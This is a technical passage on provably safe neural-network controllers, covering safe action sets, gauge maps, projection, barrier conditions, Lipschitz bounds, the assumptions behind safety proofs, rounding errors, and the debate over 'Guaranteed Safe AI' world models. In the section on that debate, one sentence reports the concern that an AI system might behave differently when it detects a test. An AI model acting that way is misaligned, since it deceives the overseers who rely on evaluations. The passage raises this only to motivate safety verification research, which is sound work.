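Instead of checking a finished network, an engineer can build one that cannot output an unsafe command. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, do this for controllers that stabilise the frequency of a power grid. Suppose linear inequalities fᵢ·x ≤ gᵢ describe a control-invariant polytope. A command u is safe at state x if it is allowed and satisfies

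fᵢ·Bu ≤ gᵢ − fᵢ·Ax − (the largest value of fᵢ·w)

for every i. The state is known when the controller acts, so the right-hand side is a number, and the safe action set is a polytope. If every command comes from this set, the system stays safe whatever the network's weights are, even during training.

Suppose the one-variable plant accepts only commands between −0.6 and 0.6. At x = −0.583, u must lie between −0.2 and 1.6 to keep 1.2x + u between −0.9 and 0.9. The actuator limit lowers the upper end to 0.6, so the safe interval is [−0.2, 0.6].

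In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2020), the network outputs one score sᵢ for each corner of the safe action set. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, λᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N)), and the command is the weighted average of the corners. In the example, where the corners are −0.2 and 0.6, scores of 0 and 2.5 give weights of about 0.076 and 0.924, and a command of 0.54. Since no weight is zero, the command can approach a corner but not reach it.

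The controller has to recompute the corners at every step because the safe action set moves with the state. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the safe commands form a square with sides of 0.5, which shrink to 0.4 after one step of 0.1 in each direction. Finding the corners also takes much more computation when there are many commands. A box with 20 dimensions, one per command, has 40 faces but more than a million corners. If no allowed command leads to a safe state, their controller picks the one that comes closest, and the guarantee no longer holds. This can happen in their pendulum example, which limits the angle but not the speed, so the pendulum may be swinging too fast for any allowed torque to stop it.

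**The gauge map.** Tabas and Zhang avoid corners. Their network outputs a vector v whose components lie between −1 and 1, and they read v as a direction and a fraction of the distance to the boundary of the safe action set. The gauge γ(v) is the factor by which the set must be scaled to bring v onto its boundary. The command is

G(v) = (‖v‖/γ(v)) · v,

where ‖v‖ is the largest component of v in absolute value. For the interval [−0.2, 0.6] and v = 0.9, the gauge is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the command is (0.9/1.5) × 0.9 = 0.54, which is 90% of the way from 0 to 0.6. The gauge is the largest of a few ratios, one for each inequality, so the controller has no optimisation problem to solve.

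The formula works only if the command 0 lies strictly inside the safe action set. At x = 1 the safe interval is [−0.6, −0.3], so the engineer must first shift it by a command from its interior. Tabas and Zhang take that command from a linear controller already known to be safe. Their later paper, *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (2022), also allows piecewise affine controllers, because a suitable linear one may not exist. *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set. For [−0.2, 0.6] this centre is 0.2, and an output of 0.9 then becomes 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.56 instead of 0.54, both of which are safe. No such shift exists if the set has no interior, as happens when the car is at the 104-metre edge of its invariant set and its only safe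 command is full braking.

**Projection.** A projection replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, so 0.9 becomes 0.6.

| Network output | After projection | After the gauge map (centred on 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.18 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

Projection suits a safety filter for an existing network because it leaves safe commands unchanged. The gauge map changes even the safe output 0.5, so the engineer has to train the network with the map in place. The drawback of projection during training is that it sends 0.7 and 0.9 to the same command, so small changes to the network's weights have no effect on the result at those outputs. Tabas and Zhang argue that this can bias learning towards the boundary of the safe action set when the best command lies inside it. The gauge map produces each safe command from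 exactly one network output. How much this difference matters has to be tested in simulation.

Projection also works for convex sets with curved boundaries. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, start from a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx and a linear controller that makes V fall fast enough under the worst disturbance. They let a network choose any command that does the same. In their model, the disturbance has size at most ‖Cx + Du‖ and enters through a matrix G, so in the worst case it adds 2‖GᵀPx‖ · ‖Cx + Du‖ to the rate of change of V. This term is convex in u, and the rest of the condition is linear in u, so the acceptable commands form a convex set. The set is never empty because it contains the linear controller's command. If the limit on the disturbance does not depend on the command, the set is a half-space,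 and a short formula gives the projection.

### Barrier conditions when the safe states are not convex

The safe action set can be convex even when the safe set is not. This is what makes barrier functions useful for avoiding obstacles. Consider a control-affine plant in continuous time, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, which may be nonlinear in the state but is affine in the command. By the chain rule, a barrier function h changes at the rate ∇h·f + ∇h·g u, where ∇h is the gradient of h. The barrier condition, which limits how fast h may fall, is

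∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At a given state everything except u is a number, so this is one linear inequality in the command. Together with the actuator limits, it defines a polytope.

For example, a robot that chooses its velocity u directly may have to keep its position p outside a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The set of safe positions is not convex because it has a hole in the middle. With h = ‖p‖² − 1 and α(h) = h, the condition is 2p·u ≥ −(‖p‖² − 1). At (2, 0) it requires the horizontal velocity to be at least −0.75, which limits how fast the robot may approach the disc. At (−2, 0) it requires the horizontal velocity to be at most 0.75. At both points the safe velocities form a half-plane, which is convex, so all three constructions can work once the actuator limits bound the set.

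The linearity depends on continuous time. If the robot moves in steps, p⁺ = p + u, then keeping it outside the disc requires ‖p + u‖² ≥ 1, which removes a disc from the set of commands and leaves a non-convex set.

The inequality must also have a solution within the control limits. Yang and colleagues apply it to a car following another that travels at a steady 16 m/s, with h equal to the gap minus 1.8 times the following car's speed v, and a command u between −1 and 1. In their model, h changes at a rate of 16 − 0.82v − 4.5u. At 30 m/s and a gap of 60 metres, the inequality with α(h) = h requires u ≤ −0.58, which is firm braking. At a gap of 54 metres it requires u ≤ −1.91, which is beyond the braking limit of −1. As in the first section, the distance rule alone does not define a control-invariant set, and Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes a valid barrier function.

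### What projection does to the Lipschitz constant

Projection onto a fixed convex set never increases a network's Lipschitz constant. Let a′ and b′ be the projections of two commands a and b. Then (a − a′)·(b′ − a′) ≤ 0, because otherwise a small move from a′ towards b′ would stay in the set and come closer to a. For the same reason (b − b′)·(a′ − b′) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

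‖a′ − b′‖² ≤ (a − b)·(a′ − b′) ≤ ‖a − b‖ · ‖a′ − b′‖,

and so ‖a′ − b′‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖. The bounds on sensor errors from the previous section therefore survive this kind of filter unchanged. Convexity is essential. If the safe commands are those of size at least 1, projection sends 0.01 to 1 and −0.01 to −1.

The safe action set usually changes with the state, in which case the result no longer applies. In the one-variable plant, consider a network that always outputs 0.6, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. For x above 0.25, the upper limit 0.9 − 1.2x is below 0.6, so the filtered command equals the limit and the filtered controller's Lipschitz constant is 1.2.

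With two or more commands, the increase can be much larger because a corner of the safe set can move faster than the edges that form it. Suppose the safe commands satisfy u₂ ≥ 0 and u₂ ≤ 0.01u₁ − x. The two edges meet at a narrow angle at (100x, 0). For positive x, this corner is the safe command nearest to (0, 0), so if the network outputs (0, 0), the filtered command moves 100 times as fast as the state. This factor grows as the angle narrows.

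*Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (2023) uses a counterexample by Robinson to show that even well-behaved optimisation problems can produce controllers with no local Lipschitz bound. Under weaker conditions, the command can jump or become unbounded. This affects the safety proof because the theorem Yang and colleagues rely on assumes a Lipschitz controller, which ensures that the differential equation has a unique solution. According to *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024), the controller is Lipschitz if the functions in the problem are sufficiently smooth and the constraints active at the solution are linearly independent. Adding variables that relax the constraints can help, but may compromise the safety guarantee. *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) instead rewrites the filter as a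 second-order cone problem whose solution is always locally Lipschitz.

### Hard left or hard right

Suppose a car is so close to an obstacle that it must steer at least 0.2 radians to the left or to the right. The safe action set then consists of two separate pieces. A continuous policy that steers left from one side of the lane and right from the other must also output every angle in between, including zero. If its Lipschitz constant is L radians per metre, it steers unsafely across a strip of the lane at least 0.4/L metres wide. This minimum width is 40 centimetres for L = 1 and one centimetre for L = 40, so a smaller Lipschitz constant, which made the proofs in the previous section easier, forces a wider unsafe strip here.

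The policy could always pass on the left, which is continuous and may be safe if it starts early enough. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a choice can reduce performance and that in some problems no continuous policy works. In one such problem, the starting states form a loop around an obstacle, and any loop in the goal region can shrink to a point without touching an obstacle. A continuous policy moves the starting loop continuously through time. If every trajectory were safe and reached the goal, the loop would have come off the obstacle without crossing it, which is impossible.

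The theorem requires the system to reach the goal. The velocity-controlled robot can satisfy its barrier condition with a continuous filter and still fail to pass the disc, because it slows down and stops in front of the disc when it heads straight for the centre. A car moving too fast to stop cannot stay safe this way.

In the simulations by Zou and colleagues, the failing starting positions spanned less than a centimetre, so random tests would rarely find them. Their remedy is a network that outputs several weighted candidate commands and applies the one with the largest weight. The command jumps when a different candidate gains the largest weight, and near that switch a tiny sensor error can change the command from hard left to hard right.

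### Unions of polytopes

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) extends projection to safe action sets made of several polytopes. A second network, the classifier, estimates the distance from the proposed command to each polytope as a score strictly between 0 and 1. Fixed rules override this score, setting it to 0 if the polytope already contains the command and to 1 if the polytope is empty. The controller then projects the command onto the polytope with the lowest score, so it never chooses an empty polytope while a nonempty one is available.

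If the safe steering angles are [−0.5, −0.2] and [0.2, 0.5], a proposed angle of 0.05 should become 0.2. A badly trained classifier might choose −0.2 instead, which is a larger change but equally safe. The guarantee therefore holds regardless of the quality of either network, but it requires a known control-invariant set and dynamics that are affine in each of several regions. Each pairing of a region with a polytope of the invariant set gives at most one polytope of safe commands at the current state, so two regions and three polytopes give at most six. Choosing the smallest score again makes the command jump, and Chung and Kousik leave a thorough study of the effects to future work.

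An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025), checks the network itself instead of correcting its outputs. A hybrid zonotope describes a set using continuous coefficients between −1 and 1 and binary coefficients equal to −1 or 1. For example, the two steering intervals are the values of 0.35b + 0.15c, where b is binary and c is continuous. With n binary coefficients, a set can have up to 2ⁿ pieces. Linear constraints on the coefficients allow more complicated shapes.

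If the inputs to a ReLU network form a hybrid zonotope, its outputs form another hybrid zonotope, which can be computed without approximation. Each neuron adds only one binary coefficient, four continuous ones and three constraints. Checking whether the output set touches an unsafe region means solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with both continuous and binary variables. Such problems are NP-complete, so no known method solves all of them quickly, and the largest networks in the paper had 240 neurons. During training, the algorithm calculates how much the input set would have to shrink for the outputs to only just touch the unsafe region, and adjusts the network to reduce the overlap. Training stops when solving the program shows no overlap.

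This training may never succeed, whereas ShardNet's commands are safe from the start. In the steering problem it cannot succeed if the network has to use both sides, because a ReLU network is continuous, so its outputs over a connected set of states cannot lie on both sides of the gap without also falling inside it. Modares and colleagues describe a common alternative that covers a route around the obstacles with overlapping polytopes. Each polytope has its own controller, which steers the system into the overlap with the next polytope, where the next controller takes over. A planner chooses between left and right in advance, so each controller works within a single convex set.

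### Treating convex terms exactly

The corner argument assumed a linear plant, but part of it carries over to nonlinear ones. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. If the quantity that must stay below a limit is a convex function of the state, the corners alone therefore give its exact worst case. Modares and colleagues compare this with a Lipschitz bound for a plant with a cubic term. With numbers chosen for illustration, let

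x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₂³,

where both variables lie between 0 and 1 and x₁⁺ must not exceed 1. The largest value is 0.9, at the corner (1, 1), so the condition holds. The function x₂³ has a Lipschitz constant of 3 on this range, so a Lipschitz bound allows the cubic term to contribute up to 0.6 instead of 0.2. The total becomes 1.3 and the proof fails.

The lower limit on the same quantity is harder to verify because the negative of a convex function is concave. Modares and colleagues add a quadratic term just large enough to make the function convex, then require the corners to satisfy the limit with this term included. This can also be conservative. The plant x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.2x³ keeps the interval from −1 to 0 invariant without any control, yet their basic condition rejects it because the added term raises a corner value from 1 to 1.6, above the limit of 1. Dividing the safe set into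 cells reduces this increase, which shrinks with the square of the cell size. Within each cell, the controller blends commands from the cell's corners, as in the linear case, and adds a shared nonlinear term.

In a simulated example with three state variables, the Lipschitz-based method could certify a box extending 0.605 from the centre in each direction. The corner method with 64 cells could certify one extending 2.51. Splitting the range of every variable in half multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ for n variables, but only variables that enter the nonlinear terms need splitting.

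The method learned the controller from a single experiment of 20 steps and did not require the plant's coefficients. It did require a list of the nonlinear terms that occur and a bound on the disturbances. With disturbances of up to 0.005 in each variable, the version with eight cells certified a box extending 1.78 from the centre, compared with 2.29 without disturbances. With disturbances of up to 0.03, none of the corner-based versions could certify the box sizes the researchers tried.

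## The assumptions behind the proofs

The proof that six checks are enough for the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w relies on six assumptions about the plant, the sensors and the computer.

| Assumption | Where the six-check proof uses it |
|---|---|
| The plant model is accurate, or its error has a known bound | To calculate where each checked command leads |
| The disturbance has a known bound | To set the landing limit of 0.9, which leaves room for a disturbance of 0.1 |
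| The controller receives the true state | To pair each state with the command the controller gives there |
| The safe set is control-invariant within the actuator limits | To make success possible at every state between −1 and 1 |
| The system stays safe between control updates | To get from safety at each step to safety at all times |
| The computer calculates exactly | To treat the controller's formula as the command it really sends |

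The proof also used the controller's Lipschitz constant. If an engineer estimates such a constant from data instead of calculating it, the estimate is another assumption.

### The plant model

A proof that leaves out the plant can be misleading. Several research groups verified input-output properties of neural networks for ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) points out that these networks still lead to near mid-air collisions on some flight paths.

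A proof that includes a plant model can still fail if the real mass or friction differs from the model's. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) relax the assumption that the parameters are known exactly by replacing the single set of parameters with a polytope of possible ones. Because the polytope is convex, a command that meets their safety condition at every corner also meets it for all parameters inside, provided the dynamics are affine in the parameters.

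If the growth factor of the example plant is exactly 1.2, the safe commands at x = 1 run from −2.1 to −0.3. If the factor is only known to lie between 1.1 and 1.3, a safe command must satisfy u ≥ −2.0 for the lower value and u ≤ −0.4 for the upper one, so the interval shrinks slightly. If the factor could be anything from 0.3 to 2.1, the only safe command would be −1.2.

Dawson and colleagues trained their certificate on sampled states and found small violations between the samples. In one simulated task with a drone moving in a vertical plane, their controller met the safety constraints in 83% of runs. The theorem guarantees safety in every run, so at least one of its conditions must have failed.

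### Constants estimated from data

An engineer who learns the plant model from data needs a bound on its error at states and commands that are not in the data. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) derives this bound from the covering argument, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the true and learned dynamics. In the paper's one-variable illustration, every point is within 0.363 of a data point, the largest training error is 0.116 and L is 0.192. The model's error is therefore at most 0.116 + 0.192 × 0.363 ≈ 0.186 anywhere in the region, and a planner can allow for an error of that size.

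But L depends on the true dynamics, which are unknown. The obvious estimate, the steepest slope between pairs of sampled points, is only a lower bound on L. Suppose the error is flat on the interval from 0 to 1 except for a spike 0.001 wide. A thousand random samples all miss the spike with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The estimate is then zero, although a spike half a unit high has a slope of at least 1,000. More variables make this worse. With four variables, a bump that covers a tenth of the range in each fills only 0.01% of the volume, and a thousand samples miss it 90% of the time.

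Knuth and colleagues therefore try to estimate how much steeper the function might be than the slopes in the sample. They draw a batch of random pairs, record the steepest slope, and repeat this for many batches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that when the batches are large, the recorded slopes follow one of three types of distribution. One of these, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper end, which here equals the Lipschitz constant. The researchers fit this distribution to the recorded slopes, test whether the fit is plausible, and add a margin to the estimated end point so that the total exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability.

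The safety proof needs three Lipschitz constants, and each estimate is high enough with probability 97.5%, so all three are high enough with probability 0.975³, or about 93%. The guarantee is therefore statistical rather than worst-case, with about a 7% chance that its premises are false. This risk does not grow with operating time, because the estimates are either high enough from the start or they aren't.

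Even the 93% is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The plausibility test offers limited protection, since slopes from samples that all missed a spike can still fit the distribution. The method also requires dynamics without random noise and at least as many commands as state variables, which rules out most cars. The bounds held in simulation. A drone with six state variables followed 500 different plans without a collision, and a robot arm strayed at most 0.107 from its planned path over 20 plans, against a guaranteed limit of 0.111.

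### The disturbance bound

If a controller for the example plant uses its whole allowance and brings the state to 0.9, the first disturbance above 0.1 pushes the state out of the safe set. It is safer to assume a larger disturbance bound W, but the actuators limit how large W can be. Suppose commands must lie between −0.6 and 0.6. The whole interval from −1 to 1 is then control-invariant for W up to 0.4. At W = 0.45, only states within 0.75 of zero can be kept safe. At W = 0.5, only those within 0.5 can, and for any larger W no control-invariant set remains.

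Gaussian noise, the most common statistical model of disturbances, has no bound, so it eventually exceeds any W, and the engineer can only ask how often. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for models that are occasionally wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a controller proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. With ε = 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of a safe hour is only 2.7%. With ε = 1 in a billion, it is 99.996%. These are lower bounds, since a strong gust does no harm when the state is near zero.

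### Measuring the state with a camera

The sensor-error argument requires a bound e on the measurement error. A radar's manufacturer can specify e, but a neural network that estimates a car's position from camera images has no such specification, and its estimates may be badly wrong on images unlike those in its training data.

In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) assume instead that the error grows gradually with distance from the training data. If R is the largest error on the training data and S is the maximum rate at which the error grows with distance from a training position, then the error at a distance D from the nearest training position is at most R + SD. This bound is useful only if the car stays near the training positions, which itself depends on the errors.

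Dean and colleagues resolve this with a second inequality. Let D₀ be the car's largest distance from the training positions when perception is perfect, and suppose that perception errors of at most e shift its path by at most φe. Then

D ≤ D₀ + φ(R + SD), and so D ≤ (D₀ + φR)/(1 − φS),

provided φS is below 1. The reasoning is not circular, because the state at each step depends only on earlier errors.

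In one example, R = 0.05 metres, S = 0.2, D₀ = 0.3 metres, and the slope bound S holds within one metre of the data. A controller with φ = 2 keeps the car within 0.67 metres of the training positions, and the perception error never exceeds 0.18 metres. With φ = 4 the formula gives 2.5 metres, which is outside the region where S is valid, so the proof fails. With φ = 5 there is no bound. The controller must therefore react mildly to what it sees, which makes it follow the planned path less closely. A better proof cannot always avoid this trade-off, because for some plants Dean and colleagues construct a perception error with slope S that destabilises the loop as soon as φ reaches 1/S.

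The method was tested in the driving simulator CARLA, using dashboard images and a simple linear model of the vehicle's motion. Over 200 runs, the controllers designed with the extra condition stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away from it and perception then failed.

The slope S again comes from data. Dean and colleagues sample densely around each training position, take the steepest slope, and add a margin to account for the gaps between samples. But the margin depends on a Lipschitz constant of the perception error, and the engineer has to assume that constant.

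The basic theorem also assumes that the image depends only on the state, but the same bend in the road looks different at night or in rain. Dean and colleagues note that their results extend to variations in the image that change the network's estimate by a bounded amount, but someone has to establish that bound. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove that the estimator with the smallest average error under the training conditions tends to do poorly when the camera's error statistics change. More varied training data helps, but it reduces accuracy in normal conditions.

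A single error bound for all states can be needlessly pessimistic if a network is unreliable in only a few places. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) replaces it with a bound that varies with the state. A statistical model learns how large the errors are in each region, and both the controller and its certificate use these local bounds.

### A control-invariant set within the actuator limits

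Safety filters, gauge maps and barrier functions all need a set of states in which a safe command always exists. The size of that set depends on what the actuators can achieve. The car behind the slow lorry needed a gap of about 104 metres when it could brake at a quarter of gravity. On ice that allows only a tenth of gravity, the same calculation gives about 223 metres. The radar range assumed earlier was 200 metres, so the car has already left the control-invariant set by the time it detects the lorry. An engineer can design for the weakest plausible braking, which makes the car drive slowly in all weather, or measure the grip and adjust the set.

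Another option is to learn the safe set from data. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) find a control-invariant set from recorded single steps of a plant, without a model of it. The guarantee is deterministic only if they know a Lipschitz bound for the dynamics. They consider this assumption reasonable because methods exist for estimating the constant from data, but such an estimate can be too low if the dynamics change sharply between samples. Their examples have two state variables.

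Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, start from a small set known to be safe and enlarge it during operation. Their system tracks all models consistent with its measurements so far and chooses only plans that are safe and lead back to the known set under every such model. As measurements rule out models, more plans qualify. The true dynamics stay among the remaining models with a probability the engineer can choose, provided that the noise is bounded and the engineer knows a limit on how irregular the dynamics are. The system may never learn some safe behaviour, because discovering it would require first trying something that might be unsafe.

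### Between control updates

A proof in discrete time covers the system's state at each step, but not its path between steps. Suppose a robot must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and it moves from (2, 0) to (−2, 0) in one step. Both positions are safe, but the straight path between them crosses the disc.

Continuous-time proofs assume that the controller updates its command at every instant, so their guarantees may not hold when a computer keeps the same command between updates. At (2, 0), the barrier condition allowed the robot to approach the disc at a speed of 0.75. If the computer holds this command for two seconds, the robot ends up at (0.5, 0), inside the disc.

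A speed limit can extend a guarantee to the time between checks. A robot that moves at no more than 2 m/s and updates its command every 0.1 seconds is always within 0.1 metres of a checked position, so a margin of 0.1 metres around obstacles is enough. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer instead model both the controller's discrete steps and the car's continuous motion. The controller acts at least once every T seconds, and differential equations describe the motion in between. They prove by logic that a general strategy is safe at all times, then check that the strategy allows every command the network gives. The choice of timing model can change a verifier's result for the same network.

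### Exact arithmetic

The proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round those numbers. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) show in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that even an arbitrarily small error can invalidate a correct proof.

Their simplest example is a robot at a distance p from a wall. It can only move forwards or stand still, and it chooses a new speed v every T seconds. Any v with Tv ≤ p is safe, because the robot cannot reach the wall before its next choice. The proof is valid in exact arithmetic. But when the robot is at the wall, the only safe speed is exactly zero, and any positive error in the speed causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because the errors can push the robot forwards at every update until it reaches the wall.

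Letting the robot reverse fixes this. If the speed may be wrong by up to δ, the robot chooses v so that T(v + δ) ≤ p. At the wall, this means backing away at a speed of at least δ. In general, every state needs a command that remains safe under the worst allowed error.

The same flaw had gone unnoticed in a published safety proof for adaptive cruise control, which assumed that the car executes full braking exactly. A revised strategy was proved safe under bounded errors. The extra gap needed to allow for such errors can be small. A car at 30 m/s that might brake at 2.35 m/s² when it commands 2.45 needs a gap of about 107 metres instead of 104.

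They then verified a cruise control network with 256 neurons against the revised strategy, allowing errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration. This took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the original proof, which allowed no errors. Another program generated code that runs the network with rounding errors provably below this limit. Allowing larger errors can also reduce the hardware needed. A simple controller for the wall robot tolerated errors of 0.25, so its numbers needed at most 17 bits instead of 32, and its running time fell from 68 processor cycles to 30.

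Rounding is harder to handle when a network chooses between a few fixed commands, such as full braking and coasting. Near the boundary between two choices, any error can flip the decision, so the proof must show that both choices are safe wherever a flip is possible. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert showed this for a second cruise control network and for two networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions.

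### Can anyone model the rest of the world?

Cruise control engineers can measure braking and bound rounding errors. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar safety guarantees for advanced AI systems in general. Their proposal replaces the plant model with a world model, which predicts the effects of the system's outputs. It replaces the safe set with a formal specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

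Some argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence, partly because an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test. Conclusions drawn from tests also depend on assumptions about the world. A driverless car's record over a million miles could stop being a good guide to its safety if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by trustworthiness, with black-box simulators near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited higher, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physics higher still. A sound abstraction is a simplified model whose predictions always include what really happens. Because nobody can predict human behaviour accurately, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for every one.

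Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such models can be achieved in the near term. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that engineers have never proved how a complete machine will behave in the physical world. Formal verification showed that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain faults, but it did not cover the landing. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

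He also argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state, and a scan of just a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. Even with a proof, he argues, a customer would have to inspect the machine to know that it is the one the proof describes.

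Defenders of the approach replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than theirs. Martinez Suñe pointed out that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. One commenter objected that proving a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens is a much narrower goal than predicting the effects of arbitrary DNA. Dickson also criticises work by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark. Omohundro answered that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they need not verify arbitrary ones. He added that the physical laws behind everyday life are known, and that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce.

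Dickson's main objections are about the model and its data, and he had already granted that AI would help with proving. The long machine-checked proofs that AI systems now write therefore do not answer these objections. Known laws of physics do not settle them either. Another participant in the discussion noted that engineers mostly measure how materials behave and rarely derive it from fundamental physics. A third said that proving what a program does is feasible, but proving that it harms nothing else would require a description of everything it could harm.

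After Nora Ammann, one of the researchers behind the proposal, published *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic replied that models cannot feasibly be both sound and precise enough to be useful, and that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if its guarantee were real. The second point is mistaken, because monitoring can check the assumptions a guarantee depends on. For example, a guarantee that assumes a minimum of tire grip is more useful in a car that measures its grip. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask for world models that can be monitored during operation.

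The first point is more serious. A set of possible behaviours must be large enough to include what people actually do, and small enough to leave the system something useful to do. This can work in traffic. If the lorry's driver may brake at any time, as hard as the car behind can, the 104-metre gap must grow to about 167 metres, but the proof doesn't depend on a model of the driver's psychology. A comparable limit is much harder to find for someone reading a chatbot's answers. Another critic asked Ammann how anyone could construct a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

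Both sides see a use for proofs about software. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write verified programs, but not as a substitute for other safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as still challenging to construct.

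## Calculated Lipschitz bounds and how loose they are

The Lipschitz proofs assumed that the network's constant L was known, but for a trained network it must be calculated. If the calculated value is too high, the covering argument requires more checks than it would with the true value.

The exact Lipschitz constant is impractical to compute for most networks. A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its neurons switches on or off, so its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among the on/off patterns that some input produces. Sixty neurons have up to 2⁶⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁸, and which ones occur depends on all the weights and biases together. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) states that the problem is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them. Slopes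 measured at sampled inputs give only a lower bound, as with unknown plant dynamics.

Engineers therefore calculate upper bounds. A network with two neurons is enough to show where each method loses precision:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The neurons cancel, so the output is always zero and the true constant is 0.

### The product of layer norms

The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1, so they never enlarge a change in their input. When one function feeds into another, the product of their Lipschitz constants is a bound for the combination. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this rule in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The product of the weight matrices' norms is therefore a bound for the whole network.

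In the example, the first layer copies x into the vector (x, x), which is √2 times as long as x. The second layer subtracts one component from the other. It lengthens the vector (1, −1) by a factor of √2, so the product of the two layers' factors is 2. But the first layer never produces a vector in that direction. The product is too large because it would be correct only if each layer received the change it amplifies most.

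This error compounds with depth, and part of it comes from how the weights are scaled. Since ReLU(10x) = 10 ReLU(x), dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 changes the product of norms but not the network's output. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the rescaling with the smallest product. For a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, this lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A more elaborate method, ECLipsE, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds, so rescaling alone gave more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

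### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019. It uses the limited slope of each activation function and treats all layers together. In the example, let d be a change in x, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two neurons. A slope between 0 and 1 means that a lies between 0 and d, so a(d − a) ≥ 0, and likewise b(d − b) ≥ 0. LipSDP gives each of these inequalities a multiplier, a weight that cannot be negative. It then looks for the smallest L for which L²d² − (a − b)² is at least the weighted sum, whatever the values of d, a and b. With both multipliers equal to 2, the proof for L = 1 is a single identity:

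d² − (a − b)² = 2a(d − a) + 2b(d − b) + (d − a − b)²

No term on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most |d|. For larger networks, a computer finds the multipliers by semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation in which a quadratic expression must never be negative.

No choice of multipliers gives a bound below 1 here, because the values a = d and b = 0 satisfy both inequalities and change the output by d. In the real network a always equals b, because the neurons receive the same input, but the two inequalities allow them to differ. The original LipSDP also allowed multipliers that link different neurons. Other researchers had found counterexamples to that version, so ul Abdeen and colleagues use one multiplier per neuron.

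LipSDP also doesn't use the biases. The network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) has the same weights as the example, but its true constant is 1, since its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0. Any method that uses only the weights must give both networks the same bound, so that bound must be at least 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that the biases matter more in wide layers by constructing networks with one hidden layer of n neurons whose true constant ranges from 0 to a value proportional to n when only the biases change.

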